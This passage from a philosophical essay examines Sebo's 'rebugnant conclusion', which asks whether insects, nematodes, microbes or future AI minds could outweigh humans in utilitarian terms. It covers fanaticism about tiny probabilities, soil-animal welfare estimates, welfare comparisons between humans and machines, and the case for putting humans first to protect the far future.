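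The simplest alternative is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Adelstein (writing as Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) gives the example of one in a trillion in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*. That threshold is too low to exclude microbes with a one in a hundred million chance of being sentient. A threshold of one in a million would exclude them, but people sensibly wear seat belts on car journeys with a smaller risk of death than that.

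A defender of thresholds can answer that the risks from a lifetime of car journeys add up, while the chance that microbes are sentient doesn't add up in the same way. If microbes aren't sentient, even a million attempts to help them will do no good. This is a principled reason to treat the two cases differently, although it doesn't determine where to put the threshold.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that avoiding fanaticism has severe drawbacks. One of them comes from a sequence much like Parfit's. You could swap a guaranteed benefit for a 99 percent chance of a benefit a thousand times as great. You could then repeat the step, each time reducing the probability by one hundredth of its current value and making the benefit a thousand times greater, or as much greater as you like. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 1,833 swaps the probability is below one in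 a hundred million. To avoid ending up there, you have to refuse a swap at some point and say that no increase in the benefit could make up for a very slight fall in its probability.

Rejecting fanaticism can also make choices depend on events that nobody can affect. One way to avoid fanaticism is to make additional value count for less and less as the world's total value approaches a ceiling. How good a gamble is then depends on how much value the world already contains, including how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must often fail to rank two gambles the way they know they would if they learned more.

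Not everyone accepts these arguments. Russell (2021) argues in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principle behind the point about learning more is inconsistent with fanaticism, so a fanatic can use it only in a restricted form, for simpler cases. Bottomley and Williamson (2024; *Ethics*, January 2025) reply in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* that reasonable attitudes to risk can depend on how much is at stake. Someone with such attitudes could accept the early swaps in the sequence and refuse later ones.

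But rejecting every long shot is difficult too. Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti‐fanaticism*, shows that a fully general rejection of fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles: that "better than" is never circular, that any outcome could be made better or worse, and that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better (a minimal form of dominance). Tarsney suggests a middle position that allows people to have incomplete preferences, so that they neither always favour long shots nor always reject them. If this is right, a utilitarian doesn't have to put microbes first, but must give up the simple rule of maximizing expected value.

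### Yayflies and a one in a thousand chance

Rejecting fanaticism does not resolve the case of the blissful gnats in Schwitzgebel's *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, because their one in a thousand chance of being sentient is not tiny. At that chance, the gnats' expected pleasure is 10,000 times the human's, and it would still equal the human's if the chance were one in ten million. Hardly anyone thinks we should ignore every one in a thousand chance, so the case challenges utilitarianism itself.

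An anonymous reader commented that rejecting classical utilitarianism isn't enough to avoid the conclusion, which seems to follow for anyone who thinks that pleasure is good for whoever feels it, that promoting welfare is important, and that more welfare is better. The last claim is the weak point, because it leads to the yayflies only if many tiny pleasures in different individuals add up to more than one large benefit, which limited aggregationists deny.

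### The dispute over soil animals

Sebo thinks we may have to count a policy's effects on nematodes as well as on insects. In June 2025 Vasco Grilo, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to count such effects in *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*. Grilo estimated that the life-saving charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell do about 90,000 times as much good for soil animals as for people.

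Grilo assumes that each extra year of human life in a poor country requires 8,700 square metres of farmland. Replacing tropical grassland with crops leaves about 1.7 million fewer soil animals per square metre, nearly all of them nematodes. He estimates that a nematode's capacity for welfare is about seven millionths of a human's, after allowing for the chance that it isn't sentient. He also assumes that these animals have bad lives, so having fewer of them is good. On his figures, removing them from one square metre for a year does as much good as 8.15 years of healthy human life. For 8,700 square metres, that comes to about 71,000 healthy years, compared with about 0.8 for the person whose life the charity extends.

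In *Animal farming impacts soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*, Grilo extended the argument to farming. He estimated that farming affects these creatures far more than it affects the farmed animals. He concluded that, because farming takes up land, replacing plant-based foods with many animal products is generally beneficial.

The main objection is that the conclusion depends on whether the soil animals' lives are good or bad, and Grilo took his estimate of this from a chatbot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a figure of minus 67 percent for an average wild nematode's welfare, relative to a fully healthy nematode's. Grilo put a very wide margin around that guess, which left a 58.7 percent chance that nematodes have bad lives. A reader asked ChatGPT the same question and got positive values for nematodes, mites and springtails. If those values are right, the charities would do enormous harm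 by reducing wild habitat. The reader thought a method this sensitive to speculative numbers was a poor way to make such decisions.

Grilo replied that any negative value that isn't very close to zero leads to similar conclusions, and that most people who work on wild animal welfare would probably guess that these animals have bad lives. He also argued, correctly, that we can't ignore a potentially huge effect just because we don't know whether it is good or bad, but that doesn't justify relying on the 58.7 percent. Nobody has measured whether a nematode's life is good or bad, so the evidence doesn't seem to support leaning either way.

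The size of the effect is just as uncertain. Grilo values one nematode at more than 2,000 times what he would if welfare were proportional to the number of neurons. He later calculated that, if it were proportional, the charities would affect soil invertebrates only about 40 times as much as they help people. By then, he was recommending research on soil animals' welfare instead of changes in land use to reduce their numbers.

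## AI systems, the far future and the case for putting humans first for now

Near the end of *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo describes two ways these questions could become practical. In one, climate change fills the world with smaller animals. In the other, humanity survives its current dangers and spreads sentient life, mostly artificial minds, beyond Earth.

### A warmer world with smaller animals

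Sebo accepts that climate change is bad for humans overall. Rising seas, conflict over land and water, and extreme weather will kill many people, although others will prosper. The effects on animals are more mixed. Small animals tend to do better in warmer climates and can spread towards the poles, while some larger animals shrink. The world might end up with more animals and more total welfare, but less welfare per animal.

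If those animals had good lives, climate change would have produced a real-life rebugnant conclusion. If their lives were mostly painful, climate change would have made things worse for both them and people. Sebo notes that painful lives may be more likely, since so many of their young die early. Either way, if the small animals had more expected welfare than the large ones, a utilitarian would have to judge climate change in that period mainly by its effects on the small animals.

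Suppose warming adds only 1 percent to a population of 10^19 insects, each with a 30 percent chance of being sentient and, if sentient, a millionth of a human's welfare. The extra insects would have 3.75 times as much expected welfare as all of humanity. If each insect's welfare were negative by the same amount, the increase would be an equally large loss.

The evidence that warming will do this is thin, and Sebo calls the scenario a big "if". He cites one study of crop pests moving towards the poles and another of changes in North American migratory birds. But pests can move without becoming more numerous, and the birds, though slightly smaller, are still far larger than ants.

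### Artificial minds beyond Earth

Sebo cites an estimate that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, which gives people plenty of time to learn to live elsewhere. They could then build space stations, or alter other planets to support life, and fill them with their own descendants and other animals. Or they could build large solar-powered networks of artificial minds that feel pleasure. Sebo thinks the second option could plausibly support many more minds and give them better lives, though he cites only an unpublished manuscript for this. He imagines utilitarians starting with a mixture of the two, partly to reduce the risk of extinction, and later concentrating on artificial minds.

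This future fits the rebugnant pattern only if each artificial mind has less expected welfare than a biological one. The figures below are illustrative.

| Chance that an artificial mind is sentient | Its welfare if sentient (human = 1) | Its expected welfare (human = 1) | Artificial minds needed to match 1,000 humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

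In the top row, artificial minds can outweigh humans only by being far more numerous, as ants do. In the bottom row, each one counts for more than a human, so the average and the total do not conflict. Sebo told Vox in 2026 that if AI systems had the most welfare both individually and together, a range of reasonable moral views might agree that they should come first, all else being equal.

If each AI system had more at stake than a human, several arguments against putting large ant populations ahead of humans would not work against AI systems. Ranking worlds by average welfare would favour the AI systems. Limited aggregationists could not dismiss the systems' claims as minor, like headaches. Someone who sees no reason to create happy beings could still refuse to build the systems, but that view would give no reason to put humans first once the systems existed.

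### Comparing a human with a machine

The table assumes that we can put a human's welfare and a machine's on the same scale. In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2023) argue that making such comparisons is important and difficult but may be possible. A substrate is the material that a mind is made from, such as the carbon-based tissue of an animal or the silicon of a computer.

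The argument begins with Bob, who has a severed artery, and Jeff, who has a papercut. A doctor should treat Bob first, and can check who is in more pain by asking both men to rate it out of ten or to say what they would pay to stop it. If the patient with the severed artery is a dog called Rob, the doctor can't ask him, but dogs and humans share enough biology and evolutionary history to allow a rough comparison. Fob, a virtual human with a virtual severed artery, lacks much of that shared background.

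Fischer and Sebo describe each being's "welfare range", which runs from the worst state it can be in to the best. Suppose an elephant's range is −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's is −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10 percent as badly off as it can be has a welfare of −0.09. An ant that is 50 percent as badly off as it can be has a welfare of only −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off even though the ant is closer to its own worst state. To make this comparison for an AI system, we would first have to find its range, but we can't observe its experiences directly.

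AI systems are also hard to count. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late 2023, host Luisa Rodriguez asked Sebo whether a digital mind that copies itself is one person or several. The answer could change a population's total welfare enormously.

Fischer and Sebo point out that even an unreliable comparison may be better than none. They imagine a firefighter who can save either an ant in a physical house or a virtual human in a virtual one. The firefighter could flip a coin or use rough guides such as cognitive complexity and lifespan. These may be good enough for that choice, but they are much less useful for deciding whether an artificial future would be a rebugnant conclusion. The top and bottom rows of the table differ only in how much an artificial mind would feel if it were sentient, and nobody knows how to measure that.

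Uncertainty about sentience is easier to handle in principle. Sebo told 80,000 Hours that if a house were burning down, he might save a flesh lobster before a silicon one because it is a little more likely to be sentient, but that the silicon lobster would still deserve some consideration. He and the philosopher Robert Long had argued that AI systems should get at least some moral consideration once they have a one in a thousand chance of being sentient, and that some systems would meet this standard by 2030. Sebo called the threshold semi-arbitrary and said they had set it high to persuade sceptics, leaving open that smaller chances could matter too.

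### Protecting the far future

Sebo's long-term reason for putting humans first is that humanity will probably determine how many sentient beings exist in the far future and how well they live. If humans go extinct, they can't build space stations or networks of happy minds. So even if helping insects would do more good in the near future, protecting humanity might do more good overall.

If a surviving humanity eventually added as much welfare every year as all insects have now, and did so for a billion years, then reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth a thousand years of all insects' present welfare.

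This argument can also reverse the utilitarian verdict on climate change. Even if a warmer world had more happy small animals, warming might still be bad because it makes humanity less likely to survive. The utilitarian would then agree with common sense, but the reason would be to protect a future that might consist mostly of artificial minds. Sebo accepts that the argument avoids one surprising conclusion "only by replacing it with a surprising longtermist implication".

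The argument relies on small probabilities, since a single donation is very unlikely to decide whether humanity survives. Someone who avoids Pascal's bugging by ignoring every chance below one in a million may also have to ignore the chance that most such donations make this difference, and would then lose this reason for putting humans first.

The case for putting humans first also assumes that future people will create good lives. Sebo warned in the Vox interview that people could repeat with AI the mistake they made with animals, by building industries that use AI systems on a huge scale before finding out whether those systems can suffer. If humanity did this across many planets, its survival might make the future much worse. Sebo answers that caring for small animals now helps prepare people to treat other kinds of beings well later, but that makes indirect effects a reason to help insects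 too.

O'Brien objects that many ways of helping people today do little for the far future. Saving lives or reducing poverty might lower total welfare if the people who benefit eat factory-farmed meat. He also cites Nick Beckstead's argument that not everyone can influence humanity's long-term course. When someone can't, a totalist might do more good by creating happy animals now than by helping that person.

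O'Brien is right about ordinary help for people. Sebo's argument supports preventing disasters that could end civilization, and building the knowledge and institutions that people would need to look after other beings. It gives little direct support to paying for an elderly person's hip replacement. A utilitarian could reply that societies work better when they care for everyone, but that is a separate argument, and the benefit to society would have to outweigh the good that the same money could do for animals.

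### Many small beings or a few enormous ones

If humanity survives, Sebo thinks the best future population would probably consist of either many more beings that are much smaller than us or far fewer that are much larger, rather than mainly beings like us. The larger beings would resemble the "utility monster" that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974, a being that gains so much from resources that a utilitarian should give it all of them. For example, if a computer network could run either a million simple minds with one unit of pleasure each or a single vast mind with two million units, a utilitarian should run the single mind.

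O'Brien's idea of efficiency helps explain why humans are unlikely to come first. It would be a coincidence if the beings that get the most welfare from limited resources were our size. O'Brien leaves utility monsters aside because they are purely hypothetical. That is reasonable when comparing people with mice, but harder to justify for a future in which people design new minds.

Sebo adds that human lives aren't a neutral standard. A small population of much larger beings could see a world full of humans as a repugnant conclusion, because it would contain many lives that seemed meagre to them. A vast population of much smaller beings would see humans as utility monsters.

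This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that human-sized lives are normal, but it doesn't justify adding up welfare across individuals. The larger beings might be right to object to a world in which enough human lives outweighed theirs.

In the Vox interview, Sebo imagined a world in which insects have the most welfare in total, a few advanced AI systems have the most on average, and humans are in between on both measures. Insects would come first if priority were based on total welfare, and the AI systems would if it were based on average welfare. A rule that combined the two measures could put humans first, but its defenders would need a reason for choosing it other than liking the result.

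### *The Moral Circle* and the Vox interview

Sebo's 2025 book *The Moral Circle* discusses some of the same questions more gently. He mentions the rebugnant conclusion and Pascal's bugging only briefly, and relies on utilitarianism less openly than in the article. He says his aim is to show that many nonhumans deserve moral consideration and that humans "might not always take priority".

In the book, Sebo allows people to give some priority to those they are close to, have harmed or are well placed to help. People who look after themselves can also keep helping others for longer. Sebo applies the same idea to the whole species. He thinks humanity is still at an early stage of its education and development, and so has a right and a duty to invest in itself.

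Sebo recommends policies that benefit both humans and nonhumans where possible, such as ending factory farming and developing AI slowly and cautiously. But he also says that if people become able to devote most of their resources to nonhumans sustainably, they might have a duty to do so, and therefore to live mainly in the service of other beings.

Sebo gave a similar account in an interview with Vox's Sigal Samuel, who thought the rebugnant conclusion showed what was wrong with utilitarianism, because humans are biologically built to care about their own survival. Sebo compared our duties to insects with our duties to people in other countries and future generations. He said the combined interests of those people outweigh ours, but we can still give ourselves some priority for personal and practical reasons. Because people are still better placed to help humans than insects, he recommends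 increasing care for insects gradually while learning how to do more.

Samuel's point about biology may limit what we can reasonably demand of people, but it doesn't show that the human population is better, because the best outcome may be one that people can't bring themselves to choose. Sebo's comparison with foreigners also has a weakness, since most people already believe that a foreigner's life matters as much as their own, but few believe anything like that about an ant.

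Sebo agreed with Samuel that an ant is more likely to be sentient than ChatGPT is today, though he expects sentience in AI systems to become more likely soon. He also pointed out that AI systems may one day make decisions for us. He suggested that if we think they should treat us with respect and compassion when they have that power, perhaps we should treat them the same way now, while we have power over them.

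### Is Sebo too moderate?

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, in their April 2026 review essay in *Ethics*, argue that Sebo's principles point to a much more radical demotion of humanity than his advice suggests. They pick out four claims that he treats as serious possibilities in *The Moral Circle*:

- Insects and AI systems, and perhaps even microbes, matter morally.
- Every being that matters has an equal stake in life, so the best possible ant life counts for as much as the best possible elephant life.
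- Welfare adds up across individuals.
- Equal interests count equally, whatever a being's species or substrate and wherever or whenever it lives.

They acknowledge that each claim could be a serious possibility even if the combination is not. But if all four are true and ants matter, it seems we should steer a runaway trolley into a human stranger to save two ants, or four if we discount for a 30 percent chance that ants are sentient.

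The reviewers also point out that Sebo's reasons for putting humans first depend on facts that could change. People might learn how to give insects good lives, or might no longer be needed to protect the future. The reviewers wish he had described the world he thinks might follow. They ask whether humans could end up as janitors on a planet covered in server farms that have a 1 percent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AI minds. The expected number of blissful minds would be a trillion, or 125 for every human alive today.

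Their sharpest complaint is that Sebo doesn't say in the book what to do if we have to choose between saving a human stranger and saving ten million ants. Most of his practical reasons for favouring humans don't apply here, because we have no special relationship with the stranger and can save the ants as easily as the human.

The 2023 article's assumptions allow an answer, but it depends on the estimates used. Suppose an ant has a millionth of a human's welfare at any moment and a 30 percent chance of being sentient. Ten million ants then have as much expected welfare as three people. If the ants would live another year and the stranger another forty, the ants' expected loss equals three years of human life, so a utilitarian should save the stranger. If an ant has a ten-thousandth of a human's welfare, the expected loss is 300 years, and the utilitarian should save the ants unless indirect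 effects outweigh the difference. If ants' lives contain more pain than pleasure, on a hedonist view they lose nothing by dying. Sebo could have set out these conditions, and the reviewers are right that this would have given readers a clearer position to criticize.

One reviewer is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve the priority it usually gets, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that implies this. They don't say which of them holds which view. They agree that giving up utilitarianism may not be enough to protect humanity's priority. If humans come first because they are more rational, sociable or creative than other animals, future AI systems that surpass us in these respects could have an even stronger claim to it.

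They are right that Sebo's practical limits are temporary, but he says so himself. In the 2023 article he writes that utilitarians will have to take the case for small animals more seriously as people learn how to help them, and should be willing to accept a growing duty to live in the service of very different beings.

They also suspect that Sebo softens his advice to avoid putting readers off, and compare it to telling a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. The comparison is unfair for wild insects, because a slave owner knows how to stop the abuse, while nobody knows whether wild insects would be better off with more of them or fewer. It is stronger for farmed animals, since people know how to stop farming them, but Sebo does recommend ending the worst of that farming.

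The reviewers make a stronger objection when they ask why Sebo assumes that humans should go on meeting their own needs. His argument about education and development can justify spending on ourselves only if that spending makes us better able to help others later, and little of what people spend on themselves has that purpose. When Sebo spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2023, Rodriguez guessed that at most a few tens of people had ever worked on whether AI systems could be sentient.
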